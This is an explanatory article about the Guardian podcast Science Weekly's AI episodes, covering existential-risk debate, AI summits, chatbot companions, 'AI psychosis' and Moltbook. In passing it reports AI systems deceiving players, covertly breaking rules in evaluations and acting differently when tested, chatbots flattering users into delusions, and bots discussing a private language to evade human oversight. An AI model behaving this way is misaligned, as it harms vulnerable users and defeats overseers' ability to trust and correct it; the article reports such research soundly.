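# Madeleine Finlay's Science Weekly episodes on AI risk and chatbots

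## What is Science Weekly, and which of its AI episodes are Madeleine Finlay's?

The Guardian's *Science Weekly* is a British podcast about science and the environment. It comes out twice a week, usually on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and most episodes last 15 to 20 minutes. Madeleine Finlay hosts it with Ian Sample, the newspaper's science editor. Between the summer of 2023 and March 2026, Finlay presented or took part in at least seventeen episodes wholly or partly about artificial intelligence (AI). Their subjects range from psychiatric diagnosis and dating apps to international summits and the use of AI in war.

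Many of these episodes concern large language models, a kind of AI. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text to predict the small piece of text that is likely to come next. By repeating this prediction, a model can produce an answer, an essay or a computer program. Most chatbots, which are programs that converse with users, now run on a large language model. The best-known chatbot is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022.

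### The format

Seventeen of eighteen episodes that the Guardian's *Science Weekly* released between 5 April and 13 June 2023 have questions as titles, on subjects such as whether to ban artificial grass, why Nasa is looking into UFOs and what people will eat in a hotter world. The exception is *How AI is making non-invasive mind reading a reality*. A title like *Is AI making us stupid?* is therefore weaker evidence of alarm about AI than it looks, because the podcast also uses questions as titles for episodes on many other subjects.

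The host puts the question to one or two guests. Sometimes there is a single specialist, often a scientist discussing their own new study. When the subject is in the news, the guest may be a journalist instead. In Science Weekly's *Does Trump want to wage an AI-powered war?* (2026), Finlay talks to the technology writer Chris Stokel-Walker for sixteen and a half minutes. Often a Guardian colleague tells the story and an academic explains the science. In the Guardian's *Nuclear fusion, new drugs, better batteries* (2023), the colleague is Sample and the academic is Mihaela van der Schaar, who works on machine learning in medicine. Occasionally the producers include people who are neither journalists nor academics. In the Guardian's *DeepSeek, weapons and climate?* (2025), Finlay discusses the Paris AI summit with the paper's global technology editor. The episode also features young people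 from a children's summit at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, talking about their hopes and fears.

The podcast also runs news round-ups, in which two or three of the science staff discuss three of the week's stories, so AI may get only a few minutes. Some episodes are recorded live at festivals, and others belong to short series. In August and around Christmas, the podcast repeats older episodes.

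### Finlay's role

The two hosts mostly present separate episodes. In September 2025, a typical month, the Guardian's *Science Weekly* ran nine episodes, of which Finlay presented five and Sample four. Finlay's were about curiosity in old age, falling birth rates (in two parts), Donald Trump's claims about autism, and whether alcohol makes people better at foreign languages. None was about AI, which she covers occasionally, among many episodes on health, wildlife and the climate. The hosts don't seem to divide the work by topic. Both have presented episodes on chatbots and on AI and the brain, and both have interviewed the Guardian reporter Aisha Down about AI companies and their products.

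In some episodes one host is the other's guest. The guest has usually researched the topic and reports back, while the presenter asks what a listener might ask. In January 2025, for instance, Finlay told Sample what she had found out in answer to listeners' questions about sugar, seed oils and immune systems. Sample also presents *Is AI making us stupid?*, from December 2025, in which he hears from Finlay and from Sam Gilbert, a neuroscientist at University College London. In October 2025 Finlay presented, and Sample told her what had gone wrong with scientific publishing.

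This matters for working out what Finlay thinks about AI. Presenters may ask questions whose premises they reject, just to draw out the guest, but a host reporting on studies they have read is closer to speaking for themselves. By that test, the December 2025 episode is the most promising of the seventeen.

The least promising episode may be the Guardian's *Can machines ever be like us?* (2023), a Christmas special with the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge. Finlay presents it and "hears from them both", but the science correspondent Nicola Davis interviewed Wooldridge, so the questions he answers in the interview are presumably hers. The podcast used the same arrangement for its Christmas specials in 2024 and 2025.

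### The episodes

Entries in italics are titles, some shortened, and the rest describe the subject. The jobs listed are those the guests held at the time, according to the Guardian.

| Date | Episode | Guests and their posts | Finlay's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency that scans users' eyes | Hibaq Farah, Guardian technology reporter | Presenter |
| October 2023 | AI in psychiatric diagnosis | Matthew Nour, neuroscientist and psychiatrist | Presenter |
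| 2 November 2023 | *Nuclear fusion, new drugs, better batteries* | Ian Sample, Guardian science editor; Prof Mihaela van der Schaar, specialist in machine learning in medicine | Presenter |
| 18 December 2023 | *Can machines ever be like us?* | Prof Michael Wooldridge, AI researcher and Royal Institution Christmas lecturer; Nicola Davis, Guardian science correspondent | Presenter; Davis interviewed Wooldridge |
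| May 2024 | *AI, algorithms and apps: can dating be boiled down to a science?* | Amie Gordon, assistant professor of psychology, University of Michigan | Presenter |
| May 2024 | *Election risks, safety summits and Scarlett Johansson: the week in AI* | Alex Hern, Guardian UK technology editor | Presenter |
| July 2024 | AI's energy use | Jillian Ambrose, Guardian energy correspondent; Alex Hern, UK technology editor | Presenter |
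| September 2024 | Whether AI will make a good companion | Ian Sample; Tony Prescott, professor of computational robotics, Sheffield University; Dr Mhairi Aitken, ethics fellow, Alan Turing Institute | Presenter, live at the British Science Festival |
| October 2024 | The 2024 Nobel prizes | Nicola Davis, Ian Sample and Hannah Devlin, of the Guardian science team | Presenter |
| 5 February 2025 | *DeepSeek, weapons and climate?* | Dan Milmo, Guardian global technology editor; young people from the Children's AI summit | Presenter |
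| 28 August 2025 | *'AI psychosis': could chatbots fuel delusional thinking?* | Dr Hamilton Morrin, psychiatrist and researcher, King's College London | Presenter |
| 2 October 2025 | *Fraud, AI slop and huge profits: is science publishing broken?* | Ian Sample; Dr Mark Hanson, University of Exeter | Presenter |
| 27 November 2025 | *Is it the beginning of the end for animal testing?* | Ian Sample; Prof Hazel Screen, Queen Mary University of London; Prof Kevin Harrington, Institute of Cancer Research | Presenter |
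| 2 December 2025 | *Is AI making us stupid?* | Sam Gilbert, professor of neuroscience, University College London | Guest of Sample, who presents |
| February 2026 | *What bots talk about when they think humans aren't listening* (on Moltbook, a social media site for AI assistants) | Aisha Down, Guardian reporter covering AI | Presenter |
| 3 March 2026 | *Does Trump want to wage an AI-powered war?* | Chris Stokel-Walker, technology journalist | Presenter |
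| March 2026 | *Exercise and brain function, hedgehog hearing, and can AI change our minds?* | Ian Sample | In conversation with Sample |

Eleven of the seventeen episodes are entirely about AI. In the other six, it is one topic among several. The Nobel episode is on the list because the 2024 prizes in physics and chemistry recognised work on AI, and the animal-testing episode because the British government hopes AI can replace some experiments. One of the three items in the March 2026 round-up is about AI, and it covers biased autocomplete tools, which suggest how to finish a sentence. The Worldcoin episode is the most marginal, connected to AI by the company's argument that people will need a way to prove online that they are human.

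The evidence for every episode named here, Finlay's or Sample's, is the short description the Guardian published with it, plus titles and dates from podcast directories, with no audio or transcripts. Such a description is good evidence for the subject, presenter and guests, but poor evidence for what anybody said, because it is written to get people to listen and the wording may be a producer's. For example, the Moltbook description refers to "breathless claims" about a robot uprising, but the scepticism could be Finlay's, Down's or that of whoever wrote the description.

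In the episodes about companies, governments and war, every adult guest was a journalist: Farah on Worldcoin, Hern on the week in AI, Hern and Ambrose on energy, Milmo on the Paris summit, Down on Moltbook, and Stokel-Walker on war. Academics appear in the episodes on medicine, psychology or the laboratory. Nobody in the table appears as an employee of an AI company or as a specialist in existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The podcast did have such a specialist as a guest in May 2024, but Sample interviewed him.

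Neither host made an episode about the two most prominent public warnings about AI in 2023. The first was an open letter in March that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The second, on 30 May, was a one-sentence statement in which leading researchers and company heads ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Finlay's episode that week was about preparations for Cop28, the United Nations climate conference, and Sample followed it with episodes on food allergies and then palliative care. Finlay's run of AI episodes started only in the autumn, around the time of the first government summit on AI safety.

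No AI episode after March 2026 is certain to be Finlay's, though she presented episodes of the Guardian's *Science Weekly* that June on the science of the football World Cup and on a new cancer drug. Two later episodes touch on AI, but it is unclear which host presented them. One, from April 2026, is about the shortage of helium, which the AI industry depends on. The other, *The week that changed maths for ever*, from 17 September 2026, is about OpenAI's solution of a problem that had defeated mathematicians for nearly a century.

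### Sample's AI episodes

Sample's AI episodes start earlier, with *How will ChatGPT transform creative work?* on 26 January 2023. The mind-reading episode of 4 May 2023, with the neuroscientist Alex Huth, is also his. In May 2024 he spoke to Peter Park, an "AI existential safety researcher" at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about AI systems that deceive. That October he asked the psychologist Thomas Costello whether chatbots could talk people out of conspiracy theories. Four more episodes followed in 2026. *What sets human consciousness apart from AI?* featured the author Michael Pollan, and *Mythos*, with Down, covered a model that the AI company Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. The other two were *Are robots nearing their ChatGPT moment?* and a live episode on how AI is reshaping minds, which Sample recorded on 3 September with Michael Safi, the host of the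 Guardian's AI podcast *Black Box*.

Finlay may have worked on *Mythos* (Sample, Finlay and colleagues, 2026) without speaking in it. Its byline includes her but doesn't list roles, and the description mentions only Sample and Down in conversation.

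## How have the episodes treated existential risk and government action?

Existential risk includes a permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, but the best-known warning is only about extinction. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published this one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. Its central words are "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

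The statement made news because of who signed it. According to the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* (2023), the signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, a major prize in computing, with Yann LeCun of Meta, who thought the fears were overblown and wrote that most AI researchers reacted to such prophecies by "face palming".

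The sentence doesn't explain how extinction would happen, but the center's website suggested some disasters, which the BBC listed: people might use drug-discovery tools to make chemical weapons, misinformation might undermine collective decision-making, a few regimes might use AI for surveillance and censorship, or humans might become helplessly dependent on machines. Only the chemical weapons could obviously cause mass death, and even they would be unlikely to kill everybody. The other three are closer to a lasting loss of control.

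Elon Musk signed the March letter that called for a pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). *Science Weekly* did not cover either document, but a rival programme, the BBC's *Inside Science*, took up the subject in an episode called *AI and human extinction*. The presenter put the question to the computational linguist Emily Bender and to Stephen Cave, who directs a centre at Cambridge on the future of intelligence.

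### The objection that extinction is a distraction

The main objection to the statement was that it drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* collects comments for journalists from ten researchers based in Britain, three of whom used some form of the word "distract". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield, said there was no evidence of an existential threat, but plenty that AI used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance was inaccurate and prejudiced. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thought the erosion of democracy was more pressing.

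One argument for this view is that AI isn't capable enough to cause such disasters. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the BBC in 2023 that current AI was "nowhere near capable enough" for them. That argument is much weaker now. According to the Guardian's description of Sample's *Mythos* episode, Anthropic held back a model in April 2026 because its ability to find and exploit software flaws could endanger economies, public safety and national security. Some experts doubted that the model was so capable. Six months later Sample made an episode about AI and biological weapons, after the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warned that AI could "change the stakes". Neither danger amounts to extinction, but a security service now treats something close to the first scenario on the center's list as a practical concern.

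The other argument is about motive. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, told the Science Media Centre that talk of superintelligence was a "distraction technique" from big technology companies. She reasoned that treating the AI itself as the danger means nobody holds the people who build it to account, and regulators spend their time on hypothetical futures. The same suspicion appears in Philip Ball's 2026 Prospect article, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, which presents the extinction story as one that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

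However, a company's selfish motive for warning about a risk doesn't settle whether the risk is real. That motive also fits some signatories better than others. Bengio was a university professor, and Hinton had just left Google and was warning about AI in public. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT at Gresham College, considered it prudent to treat superintelligent machines as a threat unless somebody could prove them harmless, but he also advised people to watch for "anti-competitive special pleading" from companies that asked for regulation.

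Nello Cristianini, professor of AI at Bath, made a different criticism that is harder to answer. He argued that none of the harms people usually discuss, such as unemployment, misinformation or discrimination, would kill eight billion people, and that anyone who saw a specific path to extinction should explain it. This seems right if the statement is judged as an argument. But the organisers wanted only to "open up discussion", and leaving out a scenario meant that people with different scenarios in mind could all sign.

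Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied to the BBC that nobody needed to choose, since work on today's problems could help with later ones. He was surely partly right: testing a model before release, for example, can reveal both bias and dangerous abilities. But ministers and journalists have limited time, and a podcast that covers AI every couple of months has to leave out most of the subject.

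Aitken was later a guest on Finlay's September 2024 episode about AI companions. She was there to discuss that subject, so her appearance is not evidence that Finlay or the producers share her view of extinction.

### Michael Wooldridge, December 2023

The first of Finlay's episodes with an obvious opening for the subject was the 20-minute Christmas special, which came more than six months after the statement. In it, Nicola Davis asked Michael Wooldridge about the future of AI, what people have that machines lack, and "what really keeps him awake at night". The Guardian included those questions in the episode description, but not his answers. The word "really" may mean that his worry was not the one listeners would expect, but a producer may equally have added it for effect.

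Wooldridge's earlier writing suggests the same view as the hint. In *The Road to Conscious Machines*, a popular history of AI from 2020, he discussed the fear of machines taking over in a chapter about how people imagine things might go wrong. The next chapter, on how things might actually go wrong, covered unemployment, biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and fake news. He wrote the book before ChatGPT and the extinction statement, so he may have changed his mind by the time Davis interviewed him.

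### The summits

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, first responded to the statement by telling reporters that he wanted people "to be reassured" that ministers were looking at the issue carefully. He also spoke of AI helping paralysed people to walk. Five months later he hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In Finlay's episode that week, she and Sample chose to "look on the bright side" and discussed AI's benefits to science.

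At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. Leading companies agreed to let governments test such models before release, and Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do so. The institute still exists, though ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The summit also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio chairs. Its second full edition appeared in February 2026.

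Finlay covered the next summit, in Seoul, about a week after it ended. The Guardian's *Election risks, safety summits and Scarlett Johansson* (2024) is a 19-minute conversation with Alex Hern, then the paper's UK technology editor, that also covers two other stories. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks defining which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Governments planned a network of AI safety institutes. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that the network's members might share information about models, monitor incidents and create tests together, and called another summit statement "pretty generic".

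Several companies kept the promise to publish their frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. Each company mostly judges for itself whether it is keeping the harder promise, to stop if a model proves too dangerous. The network of institutes first met in November 2024, and a year later its members removed "safety" from its name.

Hern's second story was about Sky, a ChatGPT voice (the episode description calls it a chatbot) that many listeners thought resembled Scarlett Johansson's in *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. According to Transformer, Johansson revealed that OpenAI had twice asked her to voice its new model, and that she had declined. OpenAI maintained that Sky's voice belonged to another actress, and withdrew it. The dispute had little to do with extinction, but it bears on how far anyone should trust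 a company's voluntary promises, and OpenAI was among the companies making them in Seoul that week.

The last story was a report from the Alan Turing Institute on AI and elections, published a few weeks before the British general election of July 2024. Its researchers looked at 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024, and identified AI-enabled interference in 19. They compared results with how candidates had been expected to perform in the polls, and found no clear evidence that the interference had changed an outcome. They were more concerned about the slower damage done when voters no longer know which recordings and pictures are real. The figure of 19 was provisional, because many of the 112 elections, including the American one, had yet to happen.

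The agenda had changed by the Paris summit in February 2025. Finlay's preview with Dan Milmo, the Guardian's global technology editor, came out five days before the summit opened. The Guardian's description of the episode listed the launch of DeepSeek, fears of an AI arms race and the technology's energy use. Extinction wasn't on the list, although the arms race could lead into that topic. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model nearly as good as the best American ones, apparently at a much lower cost. That mattered for safety because governments that think they are in a race have a reason not to slow down.

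The episode's description does not include what the young people from the Children's AI summit said. They are the only people in either of Finlay's summit episodes who were there to speak as members of the public, which is a little odd given how much of the discussion elsewhere is about what AI will do to society.

The episode was a preview, so Milmo could not report the summit's outcome. About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned against excessive regulation in his speech. Four months later the US government renamed its own AI safety institute, again dropping the word "safety". India hosted the next summit, called the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. The three summits from Bletchley to Paris produced no binding rules,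 and none of Finlay's other known AI episodes is about what happened to the promises made there.

### Sample's interview with Peter Park

Two weeks before Finlay's episode with Hern, Sample had approached AI risk differently, through a piece of research. The Guardian's *Backstabbing, bluffing and playing dead* (2024) is a 15-minute interview with Peter Park, an existential safety researcher. Park and his colleagues had gathered examples of AI systems misleading people or other players. MIT News, quoting the Guardian's report of the work, described systems "double-crossing opponents, bluffing and pretending to be human". One was Cicero, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances. Meta had tried to train it to be largely honest, but it broke promises to other players.

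Developers reward a system for succeeding at a task, and if deceiving somebody helps it succeed, training can reinforce the deception without anyone intending it. Developers then have trouble finding and removing the behaviour, because they cannot easily read a model's reasons from the billions of numbers inside it. This is the "black box" problem that Park discussed with Sample. It also counts against Aitken's statement to the Science Media Centre a year earlier that AI systems "do what they are programmed to do". People choose how to train these systems, and she was right to want them held responsible, but they don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, and sometimes it isn't what they wanted.

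Later work has made the problem look somewhat more tractable. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, reported on experiments that gave models opportunities to secretly break rules or hide information. OpenAI's o3 model did so in about 13% of tests. After the researchers trained it to consider a set of rules against deception before acting, the rate fell to 0.4%. But the trained models were also more likely to notice that they were being tested, which may explain some of the improvement.

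Dangerous AI seems to have been mainly Sample's subject. He interviewed Park, made the *Mythos* and bioweapons episodes in 2026, and discussed superintelligent AI with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2019, in the Guardian's *Stuart Russell on why now is the time to start thinking about superintelligent AI*. The closest Finlay came to covering machines escaping control was *What bots talk about when they think humans aren’t listening*, on the claims of a bot uprising on Moltbook. But a handful of episodes over seven years is weak evidence that the split was deliberate, and who happened to be presenting that week may explain much of it.

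### Do Finlay's episodes argue for regulation?

On the available evidence, Finlay's episodes report on regulation and don't argue for it. Hern was there to tell her "what's been happening", and Milmo to discuss what would be "top of the agenda". A host can still push a case through her choice of questions, which a description would not show.

The strongest opinion in any of these descriptions is a guest's. In March 2026 Finlay asked Chris Stokel-Walker about reports that the White House had used AI in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in planning the strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Pentagon and Anthropic had just stopped working together, amid concerns that the military was using the company's AI for purposes Anthropic had prohibited, and the government had quickly signed a contract with OpenAI. In Science Weekly's description, Stokel-Walker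 explains "why he thinks" this was a dangerous turning point, which presents the judgement as his own. The description of *Mythos*, which was Sample's episode rather than Finlay's, comes closest to an editorial line. It includes the question of whether the model might "finally" spur more regulation, which suggests that regulation is overdue.

There is a good case for the podcast's habit of explaining government policy through journalists. Summits are political events, and a reporter who follows them knows who refused to sign and why. A reporter can also discuss both the Seoul summit and Scarlett Johansson in one conversation, which few computer scientists could do with authority. Choosing a single researcher would have its own bias. The ten who responded to the Science Media Centre ranged from Sharkey, who saw no existential threat, to Thomas, who thought nothing could be done to prevent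 one. An episode with either man alone would have given listeners a distorted idea of expert opinion. Hern has stayed with the subject. In September 2026, by then the Economist's AI writer, he was a guest on its *The end of the world is AI?*, which considered whether a pause in AI development was feasible.

The podcast treats climate summits in much the same way. Fiona Harvey, a Guardian environment editor, explained Cop28 to Sample and Cop30 to Finlay. But a journalist at a climate summit doesn't have to establish that the planet is warming, because scientists agree on that and the podcast has interviewed many of them. The AI episodes lack that basis, because experts dispute how large the danger is. Listeners who don't know whether extinction is a serious possibility can't judge whether a voluntary promise in Seoul was a sensible first step or far too little. A reporter can tell them that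 experts disagree but is less well placed to say who has the better argument.

It is also somewhat cosy for a newspaper's podcast to interview the paper's own staff, who are unlikely to face hard questions about how their paper has covered the subject. Including an academic alongside the colleague, as the podcast often does, would help. Finlay did this in the week of the Bletchley summit, for an episode on how AI could help research. For the Seoul and Paris summits, where the dispute was about the possible harm to everyone from AI, she interviewed a colleague without an academic.

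## What do the episodes say chatbots do to the people who use them?

Finlay turned to journalists for the summits, but she mostly interviewed academics about how chatbots affect their users. An early example is The Guardian's *AI, algorithms and apps* (2024), made after the founder of the dating app Bumble predicted that AI "dating concierges" would soon filter people's prospective partners. Finlay asked the psychologist Amie Gordon whether AI, or science in general, understands what makes two people compatible. Gordon and a sociologist, Elizabeth Bruch, were designing their own dating app to learn more.

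### Companions

In The Guardian's *Live episode* (2024), which Finlay recorded in front of an audience at the British Science Festival that September, Tony Prescott and Mhairi Aitken joined Finlay and Sample to discuss whether AI will make a good companion. According to the episode's description, AI companions might ease young people's poor mental health and isolation in care homes, but they also raise "challenging questions" about technology in people's personal lives.

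Prescott is the more hopeful of the two. He helped to develop MiRo, a robot that behaves like a small animal, and argued for artificial companions in his book *The Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, published earlier in 2024. Lonely people can lose confidence, avoid company and become lonelier. Prescott thinks regular conversation with an AI could interrupt this cycle by letting them practise social skills and feel worth talking to. He hopes they would then find human friends as well.

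Aitken's published work is more about the companies that make AI and children's experience of it. She wants to hold developers responsible, and applying that view to AI companions raises questions that Prescott's argument leaves open, such as who keeps the secrets a lonely teenager tells a chatbot and who is responsible when it gives bad advice.

These positions are compatible. Prescott describes what a well-designed companion could do, while Aitken is concerned about what companies have reasons to sell. If the companion Prescott wants worked, people would need it less, so a company that profits from use has little reason to build it. The question is less hypothetical than it may have sounded in 2024. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 16% of American adults had used AI for companionship and 52% of American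 teenagers did so regularly.

### "AI psychosis"

Eleven months later Finlay took up a much darker possibility. In The Guardian's *‘AI psychosis’* (2025), she asked the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin who is at risk of losing touch with reality after intensive chatbot use, and how developers could make the models safer. Morrin and his colleagues had just posted a preprint (a paper released before other scientists have reviewed it) on the subject, *Delusions by design?*

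Psychosis is a serious loss of contact with reality that can involve hallucinations, disorganised thought and delusions, which are false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them. Morrin said in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that the people in his cases had delusions but no hallucinations or other signs of a chronic illness such as schizophrenia. Many researchers therefore prefer to write about AI-associated delusions.

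In the process that Morrin's team propose, somebody asks a chatbot for help with everyday tasks, gets good answers and comes to trust it. They then raise something personal or philosophical, and the chatbot tends to flatter them and agree. This tendency, called sycophancy, arises because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. If the user suggests that they have found a hidden pattern in the world, the chatbot is likely to praise the idea and add to it. When the user returns with a stronger version, the chatbot affirms that too, whereas a friend would probably get bored or worried, or start to argue. Morrin called the result "a sort of echo chamber for one".

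*How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) reports the team's point that a person whose thinking has become disordered may write in a muddled way, and that a chatbot will usually guess at a sensible meaning and carry on without asking what they meant. A user who suddenly announces that they are the messiah might trigger a safety response, but the same belief can go unnoticed if it develops over weeks. Tests by Yeung and colleagues with simulated users, described in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, give this part of the argument some support. Chatbots in these tests were especially prone to reinforce delusions that the user only hinted at.

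The team based all this on 17 cases that news organisations described in detail between April and June 2025. The delusions were of three broad kinds. Some people believed they were having a spiritual awakening, had a mission or had uncovered a hidden truth. Others thought the AI was conscious or a god, and others mistook its replies for real love. A later version in the *Lancet Psychiatry* covered 20 cases.

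Cases like these can't show how common the problem is, because reporters choose dramatic stories and nobody knows how many people use chatbots just as heavily without coming to harm. They also can't show that chatbots caused the harm. Most of the people had no structured psychiatric assessment, so an earlier illness could have gone unnoticed. Someone who is becoming psychotic may also sleep badly, avoid their friends and spend the night typing to a chatbot, in which case the heavy use would be an early symptom. According to Morrin's preprint, it is unclear whether chatbots can produce psychosis in people who were not already vulnerable. He was still cautious in June 2026, when *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) stated that no reported case had established a causal link.

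An older objection to blaming chatbots is that people have always had delusions about new technology. Patients have believed that radios were listening to them and that satellites were spying on them, and few people would say that radio caused their illness. Morrin answers that a chatbot, unlike a radio, responds to the particular delusion and helps to develop it. In one case that Augustin and colleagues recount, a man asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food, and it reportedly found references to his mother, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. No earlier technology could hold such a conversation, but it is still unsettled whether chatbots are a new route into delusion or a faster version of an old one.

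Most of the preprint's safeguards are for people who already have a diagnosis. A patient would write a "digital safety plan" with their clinician while they are well. It would list the themes of past delusions and the early signs of a relapse, and give the AI permission to step in gently if either reappears. The plan could also include a message from the patient to themselves, which the chatbot would show when they seem to be losing touch with reality. Clinicians would routinely ask about AI use. In a later summary of *Delusions by design?*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers add reminders that the chatbot isn't human, detection of psychotic content and a procedure for getting help.

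These ideas are sensible, but they were untested when Morrin's team proposed them, and a safety plan doesn't help somebody who has never seen a psychiatrist. The team don't want patients to give up AI. They suggest that a calm, predictable chatbot might even help some people who hear threatening voices by giving them something else to focus on.

### Evidence since the episode

The best evidence on how often psychosis worsens with chatbot use now comes from hospital records. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, 2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at an American medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared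 with three of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI harmlessly.

The chatbots seem mostly to have worsened existing illness rather than made healthy people ill. Twenty-five of the 28 people had a history of psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had brought on new ones in a previously healthy person in only three. Most of the cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024, but chatbot use was growing anyway, and doctors were presumably becoming more likely to record it.

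A Danish team led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who had warned of the danger in 2023, searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that they found 38 whose chatbot use may have harmed them, including 11 with worsened delusions. Another 32 had used chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their symptoms or for company. Østergaard called these 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", because staff did not routinely ask about AI.

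OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be more than half a million people. It counted users who seemed unwell whether or not the chatbot had anything to do with it, so its estimate measures something different from Bergson and colleagues' figure, though they think the two agree.

Chat logs are better evidence of how a delusion develops. Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, labelled the messages with an AI model, and checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and about a fifth misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Conversations tended to last much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship, which is relevant to the disagreement about companions. A third of the time that somebody confided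 a wish to hurt others, the reply was encouraging. These findings fit Morrin's account well, but the study had no comparison group of unharmed users, whose chatbots may have flattered them nearly as much.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) suggests that gullible people aren't the only ones at risk. In its mathematical model, even a user who weighs evidence perfectly can spiral into a false belief. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on conversation histories from 18 people who had reported such spirals, and the chatbots still behaved in many of the same ways.

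### Talking people out of false beliefs

Sample had covered an almost opposite effect in The Guardian's *Could AI help fight conspiracy theories?* (2024). His guest, Thomas Costello, had run an experiment with two colleagues. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A chatbot then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

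The two findings conflict less than they seem to. In both, the chatbot tailors its replies to one person's beliefs and never gets tired. But Costello's team instructed their chatbot to disagree, whereas an ordinary chatbot tends to go along with the user. Their result doesn't mean a chatbot could argue somebody out of a delusion, which by definition resists evidence.

### "Is AI making us stupid?"

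In December 2025 the hosts turned to a more ordinary worry, and this time Finlay reported to Sample. Their expert, Sam Gilbert, studies cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. Writing a shopping list is one example, and asking ChatGPT to write an essay is another.

In the best-known study of the question at the time, Nataliya Kosmyna of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group couldn't correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

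This is weaker evidence of harm than many headlines implied. We should expect people who do less of the work to show less brain activity and remember less, just as a passenger learns less about the route than the driver. A lasting decline in ability would be much more worrying, but a study of 54 people writing a few essays can't establish one. Michael Gerlich's larger survey, of 666 people in Britain, found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, but this may be because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more.

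Gilbert's own research gives a reason to doubt the simple answer. He and two colleagues asked 158 volunteers to remember which way to drag numbered circles on a screen, with some circles worth more money than others. When the volunteers could set reminders, they mostly used them for the valuable circles. This also improved their memory for the less valuable ones, apparently because they had less to hold in mind. But when the researchers took the reminders away, the volunteers remembered the less valuable circles better than the valuable ones they had offloaded.

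That trade-off works well for a shopping list but poorly for a student's essay, because the purpose of the essay is to make the student think.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social media site for AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It appeared in late January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, wanted to give bots somewhere to spend their spare time, according to Michigan Public (2026). Some of the bots soon had a religion, Crustafarianism, and others discussed inventing a language to avoid human oversight. Finlay asked the reporter Aisha Down about the truth of claims that the bots were plotting an uprising. The Guardian promised to address "what it tells us about AI, and about us".

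The bots write about plotting because their training text includes a lot of science fiction about rebellious machines, and a website where machines talk to each other is an obvious prompt to continue in that style. In *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, the programmer Simon Willison was entertained by how the bots prompted each other to write this way, while some observers believed the bots meant what they wrote.

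People were also more involved than the site's premise suggested. Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* describes how, within hours, swarms of bots were promoting cryptocurrencies and manipulating votes, much of it driven by the people prompting them. The security company Wiz, which found the site's database exposed, counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents and found that people could post while posing as bots. These findings don't show what share of the posts humans wrote, but they make the posts very poor evidence of what AI systems would do if left alone, and Park's examples of deception are a better reason for concern.

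Agents that can post on Moltbook can often also run programs on their owners' computers, which puts the owners at risk. According to Pursuit, the main risk comes from people letting such agents run without much supervision.

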